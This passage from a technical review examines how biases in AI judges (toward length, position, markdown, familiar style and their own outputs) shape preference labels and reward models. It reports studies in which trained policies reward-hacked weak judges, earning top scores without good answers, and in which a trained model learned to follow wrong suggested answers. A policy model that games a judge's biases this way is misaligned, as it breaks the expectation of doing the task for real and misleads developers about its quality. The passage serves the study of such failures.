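With b·s_f fixed at 0.5, the ratio is 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 when s_d is 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. In the last case, length moves two standard deviations for every one that quality moves. If q and x are normally distributed, the result holds for any β, not only for weak optimization.

Total reward rises by the change in quality plus b times the change in the feature, or (Var(q) + b²·Var(x))/β. The feature accounts for the same fraction of that rise as the bias does of the variance in the judge's log-odds. Length contributes half of the gain in measured reward when s_d is 0.5, and 80% when s_d is 0.25. This is reward hacking by the definition used here, even though quality is still improving slightly.

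The feature's own drift, b·Var(x)/β, does not contain s_d, so a policy whose responses are nearly equal in quality does not become wordy any faster than one whose responses differ more, but it gains less quality for the same added length.

The drifts also depend on whether q and x are independent. If their correlation is ρ, the drifts, each in its own standard deviations and multiplied by β, become s_q + ρ·b·s_x for quality and b·s_x + ρ·s_q for the feature. With an unbiased judge (b = 0), the feature's scaled drift is still ρ·s_q. So if better answers tend to be longer, training on a perfectly fair reward will lengthen them, and growing length is not by itself evidence of a biased judge.

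Soubki and colleagues observed such drift when they trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions whose prompts included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but agreeing with the suggestion often coincided with being correct. When the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three training runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The same happened in one of three runs when the suggestions were right half the time, and in none when they were right 25% of the time or less.

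### Do close pairs make the bias larger?

So far b has been the same on every pair, which makes the bias additive. The reward model then learns the same weight on length from close pairs as from clear ones. Its best fit is q + b·x in both cases, given enough labels and a model able to represent that score. Near ties make the labels less informative about quality, but they do not increase b, so removing them would not change the optimal reward.

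This describes the end of fitting, but real training stops earlier. At the first step of DPO, every pair has equal weight, so the push toward length depends on how many more labels the longer response wins than it loses. On ties with b = 0.5 and f = 1, it wins about 24 more per 100 than it loses. On pairs with a quality gap of 3, where the longer response is better half the time, the difference is only about 5 per 100, because the quality gap decides most of those labels. Close pairs can therefore lengthen responses sooner, even when they would not change the final optimum.

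A judge with a tie-breaking bias instead ignores length when one answer is plainly better and uses it only when the two are close in quality, so b is larger on close pairs. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot reproduce this pattern, because it must give length the same weight in every pair, regardless of how good the competing response is.

For small biases, that weight is approximately an average of the weights on individual pairs, with each pair counted in proportion to f²·P(1 − P). The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.045 at a quality gap of 3, so for the same feature gap one tie counts as much as five or six clear pairs. If half the pairs are ties with b = 0.5 and half are clear pairs with no bias, the fitted weight is about 0.42. The reward model therefore gives length nearly the full bonus everywhere, even though the judge was biased on only half the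 pairs.

A real judge's bias could also shift the probability of a label by a fixed amount, instead of the log-odds. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses this form for its hypothesis that stressful working conditions shift human raters' preferences. If 20% of labels come from raters whose chance of choosing a certain kind of response has risen by 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by 3 points. For a pair that would otherwise split evenly, the rise from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the fitted reward difference.

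The two kinds of shift have the same effect at a tie and opposite patterns away from it:

| Favored response's quality lead (d) | P without bias | Change in P from adding 0.12 to the log-odds | Change in log-odds from adding 3 points to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.0 points | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.3 points | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.2 points | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.5 points | 1.03 |

A fixed shift in log-odds changes the most labels on close pairs. A fixed shift in probability changes the same number of labels everywhere, but it moves the fitted reward difference least at a tie, because log-odds rise more steeply as a probability approaches 1. If an AI judge's bias worked the second way, close pairs would dilute the bias in the reward model, and filtering them out would increase the learned weight. These figures assume an exact fit to each pair, whereas a real reward model has to trade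 off fit across many pairs.

| Form of the bias | Where b is largest | Effect of more near ties on the learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The same on all pairs | None at the optimum |
| Tie-breaking | Close pairs | Raises it |
| Fixed shift in probability | Clear pairs | Lowers it |

Neither the algebra nor evidence from ties alone is enough to determine which row describes a given judge. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken responses on pairs rated as ties in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. Every model significantly favored the longer response, and the paper describes the bias as mainly affecting pairs close in quality. But an additive bias would also change verdicts mainly on close pairs, as the first table in this section shows. Distinguishing an additive bias from one that is stronger on close pairs requires measuring b in log-odds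 on clear pairs as well.

One comparison by Xu and colleagues hints that a judge's bias may be stronger at ties. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated one every time. Its estimated weight of 0.98, which came from pairs with a range of quality gaps, would predict only about 73%. A stronger bias at ties would explain the difference, but so could the estimate's dependence on the assumed prior, or verdicts that are less random than the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

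## Do judges lean in one direction when humans see a tie?

If a judge's biases decide close pairs, they should show up on pairs that people called ties. A judge biased toward length, for example, should pick the longer response in more than half of these pairs.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that when a human annotator called a tie and an AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. The share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The study compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Five models answered each instruction, and an annotator compared the answers two at a time on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with the option to call a tie on any of them.

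### Does the lean grow at ties?

Across all pairs, the judges preferred the longer response 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. The judges' higher rate of 68.7% at human ties doesn't necessarily mean their bias grows there, because the two judge rates were calculated differently. The 68.7% excludes pairs the judges themselves called ties. The annotators' 60.2% counts each tie as half a win for the longer response, and the judges' 64.9% appears to do the same, which would pull it toward 50%.

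Annotators called 94.6% of safety comparisons ties, so the set of all pairs and the set of human ties are almost the same. But the judges' share is 57.2% under one counting rule and 68.5% under the other, so most of that 11-point difference must come from the counting rule.

Overall quality is the criterion closest to an ordinary preference label, and annotators called only 13.8% of comparisons on it ties. The judges chose the longer response in 71.0% of all pairs and in 69.5% of the human ties where they picked a winner, so there is no sign that they favor longer responses more when humans see a tie. However, the second figure rests on few pairs. In Hindi, annotators called only about four pairs tied on overall quality, and the average gives Hindi the same weight as English.

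Even a clean comparison of these shares could not distinguish an additive bias from a tie-breaking one, since both change verdicts mainly on close pairs. A better test would check whether judges still give the longer response credit for its length when people clearly preferred the shorter one.

The 68.7% may also overstate the bias. Only one annotator labeled each pair, so some ties may be pairs with a small difference in quality that the annotator missed. When annotators picked a winner, it was usually the longer response, so the differences they missed probably favored longer responses too. A judge that detected those differences would look biased toward length even if it were not.

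The judges' bias toward longer responses also depended on the size of the length gap. When the lengths differed by less than 25%, judges favored the longer response on overall quality about as often as annotators did. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges favored the longer one 9.1 points more often than annotators did. The paired responses came from different models and differed by 91 words on average. Two attempts by the same policy are often closer in length, so this bias may affect fewer labels in a pipeline that compares them.

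### Are the verdicts directional or just unstable?

A judge can favor longer responses on average and still label close pairs mostly by chance. Repeating the same comparison shows how much chance contributes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of strong responses 50 times each. The two sets of responses had similar average scores, 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Only 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair, compared with about 44% expected from 50 tosses of a fair coin.

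That average combines very different pairs. On 14 of them, 2.9% of verdicts differed from the most common one, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. A close pair can therefore get the same label almost every time, or a label that often changes when the developer reruns the judge.

These runs used a temperature of 1, at which a model samples its answer according to its probabilities. At temperature 0, where it nearly always gives its most probable answer, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But more repeatable labels are not necessarily less biased. If a judge always gives the longer of two tied responses a probability of 0.55, the longer response wins about 55% of the labels at temperature 1 and nearly all of them at temperature 0.

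Consistent verdicts also don't show what a judge is favoring. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini chose response A in most of its verdicts on 21 of the 29 pairs, or 72%. The paper treats this as a preference for the response shown first, although it describes the order as randomized. GPT-4o-mini had also written every response A, and GPT-4o every response B, so the judge may instead have favored its own writing, as the paper acknowledges.

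In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested a larger group of 21 models from nine providers and found judges that were highly repeatable but biased. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias of the group, with the first response's share of wins 19 percentage points away from an even split.

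Shuffling the order of the responses makes position bias close to random noise, but the bias can still indicate when the verdict no longer depends on quality.

#### Position bias and the quality gap

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2024) showed pairs of responses to 15 AI judges in both orders. The judges were more likely to pick the same winner in both orders when the competing models differed more in quality, which suggests that position matters most when responses are close.

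Part of this correlation is built into the measure of quality. Shi and colleagues calculated each model's win rate against a baseline from the judges' own verdicts, and they counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Let w be the share of comparisons that a model wins in both orders and l the share that it loses in both. Everything else counts as half a win, so the win rate is

w + (1 − w − l)/2 = 1/2 + (w − l)/2.

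The measured gap is the distance from 1/2, which is |w − l|/2 and cannot exceed (w + l)/2. If a judge gives contradictory verdicts on 40% of comparisons, the gap therefore cannot exceed 0.3, even if one model is far better than the other.

Consistency tended to be lowest when the gap was near zero. That part of the finding is informative because the formula does not force it. Two evenly matched models could each win half the comparisons and keep those wins when the order is swapped, which would give a gap of zero and perfect consistency. However, the gap describes two models over a set of questions, and evenly matched models can still produce lopsided pairs on individual questions. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about near-tie pairs.

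#### Which way do the reversals go?

The direction of a judge's reversals is a better test. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science news articles. The summaries were nearly equal in length, and the judges had to name a winner in both orders. If reversals were random, a judge would pick whichever summary came first in both orders about as often as it picked whichever came second in both.

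The table gives both rates, first with the article above the summaries in the prompt and then with the article below them.

| Judge | Article above: first twice | Article above: second twice | Article below: first twice | Article below: second twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
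| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

When the article was above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself on more than half the pairs, almost always by choosing the first summary twice. When the article was below them, its contradictory choices mostly favored the second summary. In seven of the eight cases, the judge favored whichever summary was next to the article. Only GPT-OSS-120b, with the article below, came close to the even split expected by chance.

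Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when the two options differ little in quality. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The study had no human labels, and the pairs on which judges reversed themselves were barely more alike in content than the pairs they ranked consistently. But all the pairs were close paraphrases, so the two groups could not have differed much in similarity.

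When Zarei and colleagues let the judges answer "Equal" and changed nothing else, consistency across orders fell in six of the eight cases. Often a judge answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" on only one pair out of 2,400, while GPT-5-mini did so in up to 26% of its verdicts.

The judges in PRIMEAPE also tended not to call ties. On the English pairs, a judge that always answered "tie" would have matched the annotators on 58.9% of verdicts across the five criteria, while GPT-4o-mini matched them on 28.2%.

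#### Judges that make the same mistakes

If judges' errors on tied pairs were random, different judges would rarely make the same ones. Mikhailov and colleagues examined the five judges that best matched human verdicts. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict but the annotator disagreed. In 57% of those cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie.

That is roughly one in ten of the comparisons that annotators called ties. Five judges independently picking winners at random would all agree only about 6% of the time, and less often if they could also call ties, as these judges could. Position bias probably doesn't explain the agreement, because all five judges had almost none on average. The judges may share a bias, or they may have detected a real difference that the annotator missed. Either way, they favored the same response in each of these pairs, and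 adding more judges of the same kind would not cancel that preference.

### How consistently do judges favor length?

In the summaries study, Zarei and colleagues found the large position effect after equalizing the summaries' lengths. In the original drafts, the winning and losing summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average, yet the longer one won about 74% of the decided pairs. With length controlled, the difference was about one word and the longer one won 57%. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the revisions could also have changed what the summaries covered.

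A more direct test uses responses that differ in length but not in quality. Soumik (2026) built 50 such pairs for *Judging the Judges*, which has the same title as the separate paper by Shi and colleagues. The longer response had about 2.8 times as many words, but the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

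The other two columns below show how the same judges behaved on ordinary pairs. The middle column gives the difference between each judge's preference for longer responses and the annotators' preference, as measured by Mikhailov and colleagues. The last column gives the correlation between length differences and verdicts on MT-Bench, as measured by Norman and colleagues. A dash means the study did not include the judge.

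| Judge | Bias score on equal-quality pairs | Preference for length beyond humans' (points) | Correlation with length on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +9.9 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +2.8 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | – | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | – | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +6.6 | 0.0035 |

The studies disagree about which judges favor length most. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter response in Soumik's test (−0.12) but favored longer responses more than people did in PRIMEAPE. Soumik's result could be chance, since it comes from only 50 pairs. The results may also differ because Soumik's longer responses added words without improving the answer, while longer responses in PRIMEAPE may have contained more useful material.

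Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one. The five judges preferred the complete response in 88% to 100% of these pairs. So although Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o gave no extra credit for padding, they did not simply prefer short answers.

The correlations on MT-Bench are the strongest evidence against a general preference for longer answers. All 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, had a correlation below 0.011. For comparison, the length weight of 0.163 that Katoch and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 on the same benchmark would by itself produce a correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.08.

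If better answers on MT-Bench tend to be longer, though, even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length. The near-zero values may therefore reflect the measure as much as the judges. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions and turned off the models' reasoning, and they caution against concluding that length bias has disappeared.

Elsewhere, the size of the bias varies widely, and some judges lean the other way. In PRIMEAPE, the difference from human preference ranged from 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini to −2.0 for Phi-4-mini, a small model that often failed to give a usable verdict. Across the seven languages, GPT-5 favored length 3.7 points more than annotators did, but in English it favored length 4.4 points less. In Xu and colleagues' test of added clauses, Claude Haiku 4.5 also favored the shorter answers.

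Whether an AI judge pushes a policy toward longer answers therefore depends on the judge, the language and what the extra words contain.

### Formatting and confident tone

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's controlled tests. One response in each pair used markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullets and bold type, and the other gave the same content in plain prose. The bias scores in favor of markdown were

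- +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro
- +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash
- +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4
- +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B
- +0.10 for GPT-4o

If a judge never called a tie, a score of +0.76 would mean the markdown version won 88% of the time. Soumik averaged the results over both response orders, so position does not explain them. The same judges also showed almost no position bias on pairs of identical responses.

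A judge that ignores one surface feature may still favor another. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, did not favor padded responses but strongly preferred markdown, so a developer who controlled only for length could miss most of its bias.

These scores do not convert directly into the bias weight b. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.1, where even a slight preference can decide nearly every verdict if it is consistent. The scores measure how often formatting would decide labels on equal-quality pairs, but not how large a quality difference it could outweigh.

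There is less evidence on confident tone. Soumik's controlled pairs tested length, position, formatting and the model that wrote the response, but not how certain the response sounded. Xu and colleagues ran the closest test, comparing answers with and without authoritative-sounding clauses. Those clauses also made the answers longer, so either tone or length could explain why some judges favored them.

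A cleaner test would keep length and content fixed and vary only the certainty. For example, a judge could compare "Ice floats because it is less dense than water" with a hedged sentence of the same length. How certain an answer should sound depends on how well established the facts are, so the test would need both settled and unsettled questions to separate a bias toward confidence from good judgment. Without such tests, the claim that confident tone decides close pairs is plausible but weakly supported.

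### Do people have the same tastes?

People may also like long, well-formatted answers. If AI judges only reproduce human taste, their labels may be no more biased than human ones, but a policy trained on either kind of label could still become wordier. That may be a success if the developers wanted answers that people choose, but it could count as reward hacking if they wanted more accurate or useful answers, even when people and judges share the same taste.

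In PRIMEAPE, human annotators chose the longer response 10.2 points more often than an even split would predict, and AI judges chose it 14.9 points more often. About two-thirds of the judges' preference for length therefore also appeared in the human labels. Some of this preference may have been justified, since the longer responses may sometimes have been better.

The remaining 4.7 points are the average difference between judges and annotators on the same pairs. Ten of the twelve judges favored longer responses more than the annotators did. Without the three judges that most often failed to give a usable verdict, the difference rises to 6.5 points. Hindi was an exception, with annotators favoring the longer response 77.0% of the time and judges 74.2%. Mikhailov and colleagues used a small in-house team, so this could reflect the habits of a few people.

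The tied pairs also suggest that the judges did more than copy human taste. Annotators could have let length decide these pairs, but they called ties instead. The judges often picked a winner, usually the longer response. Still, people who had to choose might have leaned the same way. For a fair comparison, several people would need to pick a winner on each tied pair, under the same rules as the judges.

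Soumik made a small comparison of this kind for formatting. Two people judged 30 of the markdown pairs and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five AI judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o preferred it in 53%. With so few pairs, the human figure could be off by about 18 points in either direction. That margin could explain the gap between people and the lowest of the four judges, but not the highest, so at least some judges appear to favor markdown much more than people do.

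## Can a taste for familiar style decide between two responses from one model?

Unlike a response's length or number of bullet points, the familiarity of its style depends on the judge, because a style close to GPT-4o's may be quite unlike Gemini's.

A preference for familiar text is one form of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. Text may be familiar because it resembles the judge's own writing or is easy for the judge to predict, whoever wrote it. A judge may also favor responses it wrote itself or those from its model family, meaning other models from the same developer and line. When one policy wrote both responses, only the preference for familiar text is likely to matter.

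### What cancels within a pair

To see why, add authorship to the formula for a biased label. Let c_A and c_B be the bonuses that the judge gives responses A and B for having been written by itself or a relative. Then

P(A wins) = σ(d + c_A − c_B + b·f),

where f is now the resemblance gap: how much more closely A resembles the judge's own writing than B does, in standard deviations.

When GPT-4 compares a response from its own model family with one from another family, only the first gets a bonus. Katoch and colleagues estimated the weight of this preference at 0.411, which would lead GPT-4 to choose its own family's response in 60% of otherwise tied comparisons. But if one policy wrote both responses, c_A equals c_B and the bonus cancels, even when the policy judges its own work. Telling the judge which model wrote a response can also bias its scores, as the title of *Self- and Other-Labels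 Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) states, but two responses from one policy would carry the same name.

The cancellation fails if the judge recognizes only one of the two responses as its own. But when both responses come from one policy, the most likely reason is that the recognized response is more like the judge's usual writing, and f already accounts for that.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who Judges Matters* that a response gains 0.144 in log-odds for each standard deviation by which it is more predictable to the judge than its rival. This gives a rough value for b. On a tie (d = 0) with f = 1, the more familiar response would win 53.6% of the time, or about 720 more wins than losses in 10,000 labels. If the less familiar response were better by 0.1, the judge would still lean very slightly toward the familiar one.

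That standard deviation comes from pairs in which different model families wrote the two responses, and two attempts by one policy are probably closer. At f = 0.3, the familiar response would win 51.1% of ties, or about 220 more wins than losses in 10,000 ties. Fair coin flips would typically produce a gap of about 100. But the judges in this study reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the responses changed, and averaging over both orders shrinks every weight, so a steadier judge with the same taste would have a larger b.

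### Do judges favor their own answers when quality is equal?

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of responses matched for quality. Each model answered 100 questions, mostly open-ended, and two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10. Two responses counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. When three human experts grouped 1,000 responses by quality, their groups agreed with this rule on 79.8% of pairs, even though the sample was weighted toward hard cases.

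Each model then compared its own response with equally good responses from other models, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response both times in 74.1% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%. Yang and colleagues then subtracted a baseline, taken from pairs that other models had written, which gave scores from +0.307 for LongCat to −0.229 for Claude. Eight models favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses, and three showed no significant difference.

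Some of the 20 models were poor judges. Llama 3.2 3B had a self-preference score of −0.001, but it almost never gave the same verdict in both response orders, and it found the better response in only 51% of pairs with a large quality gap. Thirteen models got at least 80% of those pairs right. Of these, six favored themselves by more than 0.08, four favored others by more than 0.08, and three were close to neutral.

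Yang and colleagues' baseline doesn't remove general tastes, such as a taste for length, though they intended it to. It includes each pair twice, once with each response as the target, so a judge that always picks the longer response scores one hit and one miss. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders, whatever its taste. If a model writes long responses and prefers them as a judge, its self-preference score still includes its taste for length.

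When researchers don't match the pairs for quality, a judge may appear biased toward itself merely because the other models' responses were worse. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes this point about judges' average scores. Even when a judge votes for its own wrong answer, it may only be guessing on a hard question.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for such guesses. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer. The drop in the judge's support for the inferior answer measures self-preference. When they reran four earlier studies this way, only about half of the results stayed statistically significant, and 44% showed either no self-preference or a bias against the judge's own answers.

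On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended questions, Qwen 2.5 judges of up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess support for their own inferior answers. The excess was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. A developer who chooses a larger judge for its accuracy may therefore get more self-preference. But both of these studies compared a judge's own responses with other models' responses, so they measured the effects of authorship and style together. Only the effect of style could affect a choice between two responses from one policy.

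### Does predictability explain it?

A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and text is predictable to a judge if those probabilities are high on average. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so a judge that prefers predictable text would seem to show self-preference. Two responses from the same policy can differ in predictability even though they have the same author.

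Awuni and colleagues had judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare responses from the same families to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own responses. To avoid mistaking strong responses for favored ones, they compared the support each family's responses received from judges in that family and from other judges. Support from same-family judges was 6.7 percentage points higher, with a range from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

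The judges also predicted text from their own model family more easily, assigning its tokens about twice the probability on average. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the weight on family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Predictability may therefore explain much of the preference, but the evidence is correlational. The analysis adjusted for each family's average ability but not for the quality of each response, so the more predictable responses may also have been better. Awuni and colleagues say a direct test would vary predictability while holding quality fixed.

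Evidence from another kind of judging, in which judges check responses against a list of criteria, suggests that predictability does not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with others of similar predictability. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on coding tasks but only 1.03 on health questions, where anything above 1 indicates self-preference. However, a quarter of all outputs is a wide band, so the judges' own outputs may still have been more predictable than the others in it.

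Self-preference could also come from shared answers. In a forum comment on *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a reader suggested that a judge implicitly answers the question itself and checks the response against its answer. Two copies of one model tend to agree, so each would usually mark the other correct. This could decide between two responses that reach different conclusions, but not between two that explain the same conclusion differently, such as two explanations of why ice floats.

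Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favored stories by models that shared their character or model family. Those stories should resemble the judge's own writing more than the others do, so a strong taste for familiar style should have given them a clear advantage.

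Garg's result doesn't rule out an effect on near ties, because a slight preference can still decide them. The scores on identical stories may have changed because some characters are stricter than others or because they like different kinds of stories. Only a difference in taste could affect which response wins, since strictness cancels out when the same judge scores both responses in a pair.

### Can a judge's taste reach a student through labels?

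*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favor models trained on the judges' own writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge these student models against one another. They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 14B as the student.

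The leakage score compares two judges. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The score is the mean of this excess for the two judges, each measured on its own student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both kinds of student, perhaps because those two judges have similar tastes.

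Li and colleagues then varied the link between judge and student, using Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Link between judge and student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training responses | 23.6% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labeled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |
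| The judge wrote examples for the student's prompt, with no training on them | −2.7% |

The judges did not need to recognize their students. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own student's responses, their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so their styles did differ.

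Rewriting the responses to remove their style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. One model, Qwen3 8B, rewrote all the responses and may have given them its own style. Even so, the drop suggests style caused part of the favoritism.

The DPO result is the most relevant to preference labels. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on human-written data, then trained it on each judge's choices between two responses per prompt. The student never imitated the judge's text, and the leakage score was less than a quarter of the score after direct imitation. This smaller score may not be much larger than noise, since the score was −2.7% in the condition without training. It is also unclear from the description whether the same model wrote both responses in each pair.

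The score also doesn't isolate familiarity. If GPT-4o and Gemini both favor long responses, their labels could make both students wordier without raising the score, because neither judge would favor its own student for length. A positive score requires a preference that the judges don't share, but that preference need not be for a familiar style, since GPT-4o might favor a style it seldom uses.

### Training on predictability alone

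None of these studies had a judge choose between two ordinary answers of matched quality from one policy and then trained a model on the labels. Two experiments came closer by using text with no meaningful differences in quality.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B continue lists of numbers, five times per prompt. A second copy of the model, acting as judge, scored each continuation by how much more probable the numbers became when the judge's instructions said that it loved cats. The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response.

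After DPO on these labels, the student's preference for cats in multiple-choice questions rose by 5.5 points compared with a control model. When Magistrali and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the preference fell by 7.9 points. The labels shifted the student's preference even though the student wrote every response itself and none of them mentioned an animal.

This design magnifies the effect, because it picks the extremes of five responses and subtracts the judge's ordinary preferences among numbers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) kept those ordinary preferences in the reward. The students, small Llama and Qwen models, wrote invented syllables or numbers, and their reward was how predictable the text was to a judge with a favorite animal. Training used group relative policy optimization, which standardizes rewards within a group of responses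 to the same prompt, so a bonus for authorship would cancel across the group, as it does in a pair.

The student's preference moved detectably toward the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 usable combinations of student, judge, animals and type of text. The shifts were small: Kim and Choi describe one that changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. They detected no transfer from judges in the other model family. In both experiments, the judge scored predictability by design, so the results show that training can pass on such a taste, but not that ordinary judges have it.

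The favorite animal accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect on the reward. Most of the effect favored text that was predictable to the judge whichever animal was the favorite, which could make a policy's writing more uniform. Suppose the judge is the starting model and adds k times a response's log-probability to its reward. If a policy maximizes this reward with a KL penalty of strength β, the odds between two equally good responses become the starting odds raised to the power 1 + k/β. With k = 0.05 and β = 0.1, a phrasing that was twice as likely as another becomes 2.8 times as likely.

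## Does training on biased judge labels produce reward hacking?

Training a policy against an AI judge can raise its scores from that judge while lowering its scores from a stronger one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a controlled setting. The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge that scored responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores. They then used the small judges' scores as the reward to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) with group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

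Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. With the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 on held-out prompts. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell, and by the end of training every policy showed severe reward hacking. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it.

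The fall in the stronger judge's scores matters because a gap between the two judges could arise simply from the training judge adding the same amount to every score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias of this kind cannot make the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. For that to happen, the policy has to move toward responses that the training judge overrates.

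Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict which judges would fail. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses, where 100 would be perfect agreement:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
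| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14B judge with grading criteria agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than either of the last two judges did, but the policies trained with this judge still hacked the reward. A developer who compared these judges on a fixed test set would have had no warning of this.

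Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one policy trained with a reasoning judge and found that it earned high scores without giving good answers. Reasoning judges therefore prevented the fall in gpt-oss-120b's scores but not the reward hacking. The policy also scored well on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so a second AI judge did not provide an independent check.

Most of these judges scored one response at a time. A smaller experiment was closer to preference labeling. An 8B judge compared pairs of responses, and each response's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the policy's other responses to the same prompt. The non-reasoning version of this judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90% of test pairs, but training Llama 3.1 8B against it again led to severe reward hacking.

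These experiments show that errors by small judges can mislead a policy, but they don't show that a bias toward length, formatting or any other named feature caused the failure. The policies may have found unusual text that the judges scored badly wrong, rather than exploiting preferences that also decide ordinary close pairs. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment in which the bias is known in advance.

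### Planting a known bias

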